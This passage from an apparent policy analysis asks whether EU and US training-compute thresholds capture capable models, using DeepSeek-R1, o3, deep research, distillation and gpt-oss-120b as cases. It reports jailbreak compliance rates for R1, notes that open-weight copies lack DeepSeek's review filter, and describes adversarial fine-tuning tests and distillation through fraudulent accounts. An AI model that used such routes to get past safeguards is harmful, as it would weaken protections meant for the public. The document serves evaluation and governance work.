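The risk control is a keyword filter that sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review. DeepSeek runs it on its own service, but people who download R1 don't get it, so the 85.9% figure is more relevant for an open-weight model. Comparing that figure with OpenAI's results isn't quite fair, because those results include whatever filters OpenAI runs. Comparing R1 with V3 is fairer because they share a base. R1 was much easier to jailbreak, and the difference must come from the models' later training.

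The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported a similar result in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, the May 2025 version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center also found that DeepSeek's models performed worse than the best American ones at software engineering and hacking, though some of those American models were newer than R1.

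These tests measure how willing the model is to help, not how useful its help is. A model can agree to explain how to make a nerve agent and then get the chemistry wrong, or repeat what is already on the internet. DeepSeek's report has no experiment like Meta's with Llama 3.1 405B, which tested whether the model helped people plan attacks. DeepSeek does say that R1's better reasoning makes the dangerous plans it can produce more feasible to carry out, a significant admission from a developer, but it doesn't measure the effect.

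OpenAI's assessment of o1 is probably the best available guide to R1's dangerous capabilities, because the two models had similar scores. If R1 was also at about OpenAI's medium level, it could give some help to experts but was below the level at which OpenAI would have refused to release it. The same capability was riskier in R1 than in o1, because R1 had much weaker safeguards and anybody could modify it. This is still not evidence that R1 could do anything especially dangerous, and I would count it as a capable model below the compute thresholds rather than a dangerous one that they failed to capture.

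By the AI Act's own standard, though, the compute threshold missed R1. In January 2025, R1 came close enough to o1 that it very plausibly matched the most advanced models, and it used about a third of the compute that triggers the presumption. The Commission could have designated R1 once the duties applied in August 2025, but by then OpenAI had released o3 and xAI had released Grok 4, so the case that R1 was among the most advanced models was much weaker.

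### What happens as reinforcement learning grows

The reinforcement-learning stage in o1 and R1 cost so little that it added hardly any compute toward the thresholds, but spending on such training later rose. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million was enough to produce huge gains, and that companies were working to spend hundreds of millions or billions. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can reasoning models scale* that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy around 10^26 FLOP, so a reinforcement-learning stage of that size could reach the US threshold on its own.

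OpenAI's o3 came out about four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute for its reasoning training. The tenfold figure comes from a chart that OpenAI showed at the launch without explaining its horizontal axis. Epoch AI thinks the axis shows reasoning compute, not total compute, because the chart places the earliest version of o1 at a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and that version still scored about 25% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with so little total training would do very badly on it. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pre-training.

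Both lines count these operations, so as the stage grows, a smaller base model is enough to put the total over the line:

| Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Total compared with pre-training | Pre-training at which the total reaches the EU line |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| equal | 2 times | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 11 times | 9.1 × 10^23 |

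A model built on V3-Base would cross the EU threshold if its developer spent about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP on later training. That is around 11 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1's later training, or 37 times the figure calculated from DeepSeek's chip-hours. One or two increases in compute as large as the one from o1 to o3 would be enough.

Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind expect total training compute to become a worse guide to capability, because reasoning training improves a model more per operation than pre-training does. If that advantage persists at larger scales, a developer could build a very capable model with a fraction of the compute set by either threshold.

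Ord's estimates suggest it won't persist. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, letting the model reason with 100 times more compute raised its AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The o3 chart fits this fairly well, since scores rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

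He then estimates the compute needed to match a jump between GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times more compute at run time gives about the same benefit. Reinforcement learning seems to need twice as many orders of magnitude as run-time compute, or 1,000,000 times more. Part of the reason is that a model can learn from every token in pre-training, whereas in reinforcement learning a long attempt at a problem may show only whether the answer was right.

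Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute while that stage was tiny. Ord illustrates this with the step from o1 to o3, which might have raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies it by nearly ten. In October 2025 he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to equal compute in the two stages, and that after one more tenfold increase, further gains would require much larger increases in total compute.

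These are rough estimates. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its o1 charts, most of the evidence comes from one company's models on one mathematics competition, and a different choice of training problems could change the slope. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that better data and algorithms, rather than more compute, drove most of the early progress, in which case models could keep improving without a matching rise in total training compute. But if Ord is even roughly right, the leading developers can't get much further with reinforcement learning unless they use enough compute to push their models towards or over the thresholds.

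Developers that follow OpenAI and DeepSeek, however, can use far less compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1 after reinforcement learning that used less than 1% of its original base model's pre-training compute. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was less than 0.01%. Before reinforcement learning, Nvidia had trained its model on data generated by R1, and Microsoft had trained its own on data from OpenAI's o3-mini.

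## OpenAI's o3 and deep research: capability bought when the model is run

Both thresholds count the compute used to train a model to reason at length, but not the compute the finished model uses each time it reasons. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, which in one test used thousands of dollars' worth of compute on each puzzle. In February 2025 the company released deep research, a web-browsing research assistant built on an early version of o3, and warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

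### Ways to spend compute on an answer

The simplest way to use more inference-time compute is to let the model reason for longer. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so producing ten times as many tokens takes about ten times as much compute, and somewhat more when the text gets very long.

A user can also have the model attempt the same problem many times and then select an answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

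1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to solve it in 1,000. More attempts don't help if the model can never solve the problem. The user also has to find the successful attempt among the failures. A program can do this for code, by running tests, and for formal mathematical proofs. For other problems, the user can take the most common answer or ask another model to judge, but either method may pick a wrong answer.

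Tools are another way to use more compute when a model is run. A model that can browse the web or run code can read the result, reason about it and try again. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that one such task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, each with its own long reasoning.

### What o3's puzzle scores cost

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Most people find them easy, but GPT-4o scored only 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the o3 preview's scores on 100 unpublished puzzles at two settings.

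| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Dividing the tokens by the attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings. The high setting therefore gave o3 about 170 times as many attempts, not more reasoning on each one. This cut the share of puzzles it failed from 24.3% to 12.5%. OpenAI did not publish how o3 chose among the attempts.

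The dollar figures are less certain than the scores. ARC Prize calculated them from the later price of o3-pro, a more expensive version of o3, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reports a much higher earlier estimate. On either estimate, the high setting cost more per puzzle than a person, who would solve one for about $5.

All this computation was still tiny compared with training. Epoch AI found that the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of a model's training compute. If a single inference means one token, a model trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for o1, needs roughly 6 × 10^12 operations per token. The 5.7 billion tokens for all 100 puzzles would then take about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or a thousandth of the training compute. Counting the whole test toward o3's total would not have moved the model across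 either threshold.

Only part of the jump from GPT-4o's 5% came from extra computation at run time. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize thought that no amount of extra compute would have got the same results from GPT-4. o3 first had to learn, through reinforcement learning, to use long reasoning well.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and offered less inference-time compute. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score. The slower answers were more often wrong, though this may only mean that o3 spent longer on harder puzzles.

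ARC Prize later reported that o3 at its high setting scored 60.8% at $0.50 a puzzle, while o3-pro scored no better (59.3%) at $4.16, about eight times the cost.

### Deep research and biological threats

OpenAI made deep research by training an early version of o3 to search the web, read what it found and write long reports. It could also run code. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rates it medium risk for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, persuasion and acting autonomously. It was the first model the company rated medium risk for cybersecurity.

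For biology, this meant that the model could help experts reproduce a known threat, as it had for o1 two months earlier. OpenAI added a new warning that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create such threats. Models with that ability would be high-risk under OpenAI's rules, and the company expected its models to reach that level soon.

The test results were mixed. Before its safety training, deep research scored 62% on 350 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score. When the model had to find and explain mistakes in laboratory protocols in its own words, it scored at most 28%, compared with a median of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates. Novices would need that kind of help when an experiment fails, so the second result gives some reason to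 doubt how close the model was to being able to help them.

The hacking tests show the effect of repeated attempts more directly. In these practice challenges, the model had to break into a vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text.

| Level of challenge | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 92% |
| University | 56.8% | 91% |
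| Professional | 29.6% | 70% |

If every professional challenge had been equally hard for the model, a success rate of 29.6% per attempt would have become 98.5% over 12 attempts. The actual figure was 70%, so there must have been challenges it almost never solved. Browsing inflated these scores because the model sometimes found published solutions. After OpenAI removed those attempts, the single-attempt rate for professional challenges fell to 17.7%, and browsing no longer gave a clear advantage.

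OpenAI attributes the progress of its reasoning models to their ability to reason and use inference-time compute, but the system card does not separate the effect of this ability from that of deep research's additional training. OpenAI warns in the card that the results are a lower bound on what the model can do, and that letting it work longer might reveal more capabilities.

In June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems said he expected some of o3's successors to reach the high level for biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, describes a model from the same family as o3 that combines deep research with the ability to operate websites. OpenAI classified it as high for biology because of the risk that it could meaningfully help novices, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. This classification is stronger evidence of danger than deep research's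 medium rating, which was only a warning.

The EU threshold probably captured both systems, since Epoch AI lists o3 as probably above 10^25 FLOP. The US threshold of 10^26 is less likely to have done so, since Toby Ord thinks deep research was below it. If ChatGPT agent was also below 10^26, the US order would have missed a model that OpenAI itself considered dangerous, but OpenAI has not published the training compute.

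### Ord's argument

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that inference-time compute weakens the case for training-compute thresholds. His argument, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, goes roughly as follows:

1. Governments use training compute to pick out the most capable models, because capability has tended to rise with it.
2. A finished model also performs better with more inference-time compute. Ten times more can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training.
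3. With enough of it, a model below a threshold could therefore perform like a model above the threshold.
4. Users don't have to pay for this on every task. They can spend 100,000 times more on a few important ones.
5. The thresholds ignore inference-time compute, so they can miss models that are as capable as the ones they capture.

Ord suggests, for example, that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference-time compute. This fits his general estimate that each tenfold increase in inference-time compute is equivalent to three to ten times more pre-training. Four such increases would make the model equivalent to one trained with between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP. But the example is a projection from that estimate, and Ord cites no model that has done this. Ansari (2026) similarly claims in *Beyond Training*, also without a measurement,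 that 10^24 FLOP of training might be enough for a capability that would otherwise take 10^26.

Ord qualifies the argument himself. Performance often stops improving after inference-time compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and getting past that plateau takes substantial research and engineering. Models with more training compute also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. He concludes that thresholds may need adjusting, and does not recommend abandoning them.

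He also thinks companies are raising the plateaus, and points out that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But that figure compares two different models. In the ARC-AGI test, the compute used by o3 alone varied by a factor of 172.

Developers can also use inference-time compute to train the next model. They let a model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeat. To show how far this can go, Ord cites AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, which improved by learning from its own searches. The final version's estimated rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is still about the level of a professional player. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works as well for language models.

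The EU threshold would handle this case better, because the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data. But Ord notes that the EU duties apply only when a company puts the model on the European market, so a company could improve a model this way and use it internally without outside scrutiny.

### How much training can it replace?

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is the best test of Ord's argument so far. It compares public benchmark results with estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which proposes an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and so has an interest in thresholds working, though the analysis is his own.

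He grouped each benchmark's results by the number of tokens the models used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Returns diminished in every half-year period he examined, and beyond some point more tokens stopped helping. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually make use of more of them, but the benefit of each further increase showed no consistent trend. Models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget.

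Ruiloba Portilla then estimates how many extra tokens make up for less training. To score 70% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He concludes that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. But 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, and 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. He may have confused "14 times" with "1.4 orders".

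The difference is small over a single order of magnitude but grows over the three orders in Ord's example:

| Source of the rate | Extra inference to replace one order of training | To replace three orders |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | 14 times | about 3,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | 25 times | about 16,000 times |
| Epoch AI, for the programming model AlphaCode | 32 times | about 32,000 times |
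| Ord's general range | 10 to 100 times | 1,000 to 1,000,000 times |

Ord's 10,000 is well within these figures. Ruiloba Portilla says his results slightly undermine Ord's example, but his exchange rate supports it. The plateaus do count against it, because the last column assumes that the rate stays the same across all three orders of magnitude.

There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The rate comes from a score that models at both levels of training could reach. A model whose best possible score is 75% can use more tokens to make up for less training until it reaches that score, but no number of tokens will get it to the 90% that a larger model might reach. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a rule of thumb that each technique for trading training compute against inference compute saves around one order of magnitude. By that rule, replacing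 three orders of magnitude would take several techniques whose benefits add up.

The data also cover a narrow range. The token counts are totals for the whole 198-question benchmark. If each model answered every question once, 111,300 tokens is about 560 per question and 1.6 million is about 8,100, both ordinary lengths for a reasoning model. Three thousand times 560 tokens is about 1.7 million, around 30 times as long as one of o3's attempts at a puzzle. Most models couldn't produce that as a single line of reasoning, so a user would have to combine many attempts, which Ruiloba Portilla's analysis does not cover.

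Repeated attempts may improve results further when a program can check the answers. Brown (2025) found that the share of problems a model solved at least once often rose steadily with each tenfold increase in attempts, over four orders of magnitude. With automatic checking, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat a single attempt by GPT-4o on every task studied. Meta reported training its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would put an 8-billion-parameter version at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-4o. This strongly supports the third step of Ord's argument, but only for tasks with a reliable checker, and GPT-4o had only one attempt.

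Counting tokens also overstates the extra computation, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. By the square-root rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute would use about a third as much compute per token, so 14 times the tokens would take only four to five times the compute. The reduction depends on how the models are designed. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters on each token.

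Ruiloba Portilla compared these two models in more detail because OpenAI released them on the same day and let users set how long they reason. Both are below the EU threshold, at about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger model and 5.5 × 10^23 for the smaller. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark, but which model gained more from longer reasoning depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, where a model uses tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more.

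The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla writes that inference replaces training most effectively on such tasks, but his results suggest the opposite, because the smaller model fell further behind as both reasoned for longer. That result is somewhat reassuring, since planning a cyberattack or making a weapon is long and difficult. But the evidence is weak, because he calculated each model's rate of improvement from only two settings.

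The evidence makes it plausible that inference-time compute can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute, and more on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Replacing three orders of magnitude is still speculative. The EU threshold is therefore most likely to miss dangerous models among those trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, which include DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Ord has suggested a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to reason at length.

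### A few expensive runs

Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times more inference-time compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. This would limit mass fraud or propaganda, but it would do much less to stop somebody who needs a few very good answers, such as how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon.

At o3's high setting, ten tasks would have cost about $46,000. A criminal group might spend that much to break into a bank, though few people would spend it to solve puzzles. A smaller open-weight model could be much cheaper to run. By the square-root rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs about 10^12 operations per token. If it normally writes 10,000 tokens and someone lets it write 10,000 times as many, the total is 10^20 FLOP, or about half a week's work for one Nvidia A100 at its rated speed. Chips run well below that speed when they generate text, so the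 job might take weeks, but many people could afford to rent several chips for a few weeks.

Prices are also falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one collection of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year. His other estimates range from 27 to 32,000, so the exact figure is unreliable, but cost is clearly not a lasting barrier.

How much danger comes from spending more on running a model depends largely on whether the user can recognise a good answer. An attacker can test a thousand pieces of attack code on a copy of the target system and keep the one that works. A novice with a thousand laboratory protocols would have to try them in a laboratory, where each trial takes time, materials and skill. Generating many answers should therefore increase the danger from hacking much more than from biological weapons. Longer reasoning and web searches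 could still help with biology, because they can improve a single answer.

Who runs the model also matters. A company that hosts its own model can limit how long the model reasons and watch for misuse, and OpenAI did not offer the preview's level of compute in the released o3. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it without these company controls. None of the evidence so far shows a model below the EU threshold becoming dangerous through inference-time compute alone, but a few successful runs in private would be hard for anyone else to detect.

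### The EU's rules for testing

The EU's code of practice accounts for inference-time compute. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the full text, directs developers to use testing methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model, such as adapting inference-time compute. Tests must draw out at least as much capability as the relevant misusers could, and testers need enough compute for long and repeated runs. The code also notes that a small number of people or events can cause disproportionate harm, so a developer can't dismiss a dangerous result just because it would be too expensive for most users to produce.

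Developers already do some of this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review of their published tests, found flexible token limits in hacking tests, and results based on five attempts per question in tests on biological, chemical and similar weapons. Five attempts is far fewer than the 1,024 that o3 made at each puzzle. Caparelli Piochi adds that a test at one compute budget can become outdated if the developer later lets the model use more compute, and proposes testing models at the largest budget that users will be able to select, but open-weight models have no such maximum.

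The European Commission explains that these rules apply only to developers whose models the AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train does not have to test it at any inference budget unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. To justify a designation, the Commission would need evidence of what the model can do when it runs for a long time, and it might have to pay for the necessary tests itself.

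## Distilled and small models: capability inherited from a larger model

Developers can make a small model more capable by training it on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek released six distilled models with R1 in January 2025, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. If they are right, a model below a compute threshold can inherit capability from another company's model above it.

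### Two ways to learn from a teacher

In the older method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%. The training software then adjusts the student to reduce this error:

error = − Σ (teacher's probability for a token) × log(student's probability for that token)

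The sum covers every token in the models' vocabulary. Ordinary pre-training uses the same formula, but with a probability of 100% for the token that actually came next. The teacher's probabilities give the student more information, such as that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and "banana" isn't.

Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example of distillation. It kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, Google's language model BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. More recently, Meta distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

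Training a student model to match a larger teacher's output probabilities can take a lot of compute, because the teacher has to process all of the student's training text. The teacher uses about two operations per parameter for each token. A teacher with ten times as many parameters as the student therefore uses about 20 operations per student parameter for each token, compared with six for training the student itself. The developer also needs access to the teacher's probabilities, so the method mainly suits companies that own the teacher or can download it.

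In the other method, the teacher generates answers and the developer fine-tunes the student on them as ordinary text. The developer needs only the text of the answers, so anyone who can use the teacher through a website or a paid service can try it. DeepSeek used this method to distill R1 into smaller models.

### What R1's students gained

DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, each on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 of these were answers to questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek used an unfinished version of R1 to generate several answers to each question, and kept only correct ones. The other 200,000 or so samples covered tasks such as writing and translation, and came largely from the process DeepSeek had used to train V3.

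The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, so the whole set was about 4.3 billion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that each student was trained on it for two or three passes. For the 32-billion-parameter student, three passes would take 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.29 × 10^10), or about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is about 1/4,000 of the EU threshold.

| Model | Compute added by distillation | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
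|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^20 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 5.4 × 10^20 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 2.5 × 10^21 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 5.4 × 10^21 | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1, the teacher | – | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | – | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

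LiveCodeBench is a programming test. DeepSeek did not publish the students' scores from before distillation, but Meta reported that Llama 3.3 70B, the base for the largest student, scored 50.5% on GPQA Diamond. Distillation raised this by about 15 points, though the two companies may have tested slightly differently. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the nearest comparison is an older Qwen mathematics model of the same size, which scored 7.9% on AIME.

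DeepSeek highlights that its smallest distilled model easily beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics. But the same model did far worse than GPT-4o at programming, and it scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation seems to transfer problem-solving methods to a small model more easily than knowledge. This is somewhat reassuring about biological weapons, because helping someone make them requires a lot of knowledge.

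DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn the same skills without training on a larger model's answers. It put Qwen2.5-32B through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, or over five million attempts at problems. The result scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model, which was trained on R1's answers. In earlier experiments with even smaller models, reinforcement learning had barely improved AIME scores. Finding good reasoning takes a lot of compute, but once a large model has found it, smaller models can be trained to copy it with much less. DeepSeek adds that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

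### Counting the student's compute

The compute used to make the 32-billion-parameter student depends on which steps one counts. Its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP if Alibaba trained it on as much text as the 72-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to generate the student's fine-tuning data, including discarded answers. At the rate DeepSeek's chips achieved when pre-training V3, this is about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is probably too high because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when pre-training. Training R1, the teacher model, took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

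| What is counted | Total | Share of the EU line |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 2.5 × 10^21 | 0.03% |
| Also generating the data | 8.7 × 10^21 | 0.09% |
| Also pre-training the student's base model | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Also training the teacher | 7.0 × 10^24 | 70% |

The student stays below both thresholds under every way of counting its compute, mainly because R1 took so little compute to train. If the teacher had taken more, the choice of counting method would matter. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write much of the training text for its small model phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates that this took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. GPT-4o's own training took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If Microsoft had to count that, phi-4 would be at nearly four times the EU threshold even without its own training compute.

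### What the rules say

The EU's guidelines would put the 32-billion-parameter student in the third row of the table. The European Commission wants developers to count the compute behind any existing parameters they build on, so Qwen's pre-training counts. The compute used to generate the private training data also counts, and the guidelines make no exception for data from another company's model. R1's own training doesn't count. Neither does the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody can reliably tell it from other public text. If DeepSeek had published its 800,000 samples, another developer could have trained on them without counting the compute used to generate them.

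Summaries of the guidelines can be misleading. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), on its blog Technology's Legal Edge, writes that the compute count for distilled and quantised versions of a model must include the compute used to create the original. This seems right for quantisation, which stores the same parameters less precisely. For distillation, it contradicts the guidelines, which explicitly exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

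A distilled model's classification is less clear when the same company owns both models. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model, and it names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to decide what counts as a separate model. A company's distilled model might therefore share its teacher's classification, even though the teacher's training compute isn't counted in the student's total. But a student that had its own large pre-training run, as the smaller Llama 4 models presumably did, looks more like a separate model.

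Under another rule, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify someone else's model take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Qwen2.5-32B, a third would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 400 times what DeepSeek used to fine-tune it, so DeepSeek would not take on those duties. DLA Piper notes that fine-tuning can change a model's capabilities significantly with far less than a third of the compute, and the models distilled from R1 are a good example.

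The American order and the Commerce Department's proposed rule did not mention synthetic data. Epoch AI writes that the order did not count it, which is a reasonable reading. Neither text suggests that a developer would have had to count the compute used to train a teacher model.

There is a good case for leaving the teacher's training compute out of a student's total. Otherwise the same training run would count again for every student, and a hobbyist who fine-tuned a tiny model on a few of GPT-4o's answers would be above the EU threshold. Even R1's weakest student would have a higher total than R1 itself. But without the teacher's compute, the total is a poor measure of how much capability the student inherited.

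### Were the small models dangerous?

The models distilled from R1 have shown no known signs of danger. Two of OpenAI's models provide a better test, because OpenAI assessed their dangerous capabilities directly, but it has not said how much distillation contributed to either model.

OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025, and Epoch AI judged that its training compute was probably below the EU threshold. In its system card, OpenAI rated the model medium risk for persuasion, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomy, and low risk for cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to reach medium for autonomy, because it was better at programming and research engineering than earlier ones. A high rating would have required the ability to do real machine-learning research, and the model still did poorly on tests of that ability.

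OpenAI rated the smaller model medium for autonomy. Two months earlier it had rated o1 low, although o1 was probably above the EU threshold. This is evidence that the threshold ranked the two models wrongly on this risk, but not that it missed a dangerous model, because OpenAI's rules allowed the release of models rated medium. OpenAI released the next model in the series, o4-mini, in April 2025 and found that it did not reach the high level for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

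The other model is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. OpenAI reported that training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission's guidelines contain a worked example for this type of chip, which assumes that it runs at half its rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The same method gives:

(2.1 × 10^6 hours) × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

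This is a little lower than Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 4.9 × 10^24, which would require the chips to run at about two-thirds of that speed. OpenAI gave the chip-hours in its description of pre-training, so they may not include the later reinforcement learning. That stage would have had to use more compute than pre-training to put the model over the EU threshold.

Because anybody can modify an open-weight model, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks relevant to biological weapons, to test what a capable attacker might turn it into. The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" capability level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but OpenAI did not think it substantially advanced the frontier.

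This is better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, and the EU rules did not require it. It still depends on OpenAI's tests and its definition of "high" capability. A month earlier, the company had classified ChatGPT agent, from the same family as o3, as high for biology, so gpt-oss-120b may have fallen only slightly short of that level. The test also could not show what would happen if somebody later fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on the answers of a much stronger teacher. On the evidence of August 2025, though, a model trained with less than half the EU threshold's compute was not dangerous by its developer's standard, even after a serious attempt to make it so.

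### Accusations of unauthorised distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting capabilities from its Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it claims that they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with requests from ordinary customers.

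| Developer | Exchanges claimed | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming and tool use |

Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce training data like the samples used to train R1's distilled models. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers, acting as the reward model in reinforcement learning. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, and says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

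OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of this charge in its R1 paper, denying that it deliberately used OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of V3's pre-training. That denial covers only one stage of one model's training, so it doesn't settle whether DeepSeek used Claude or OpenAI's models later.

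The public evidence for the 2026 claims comes almost entirely from the accusers. Anthropic says it identified the companies with "high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that unnamed industry partners saw the same activity in some cases. It has not published the records, so outsiders can't check them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) and Fortune (2026) both attribute the figures to Anthropic. Fortune describes the allegation as a violation of corporate law, but Anthropic's post alleges violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Just Security treats it as clear that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, which goes further than the evidence supports.

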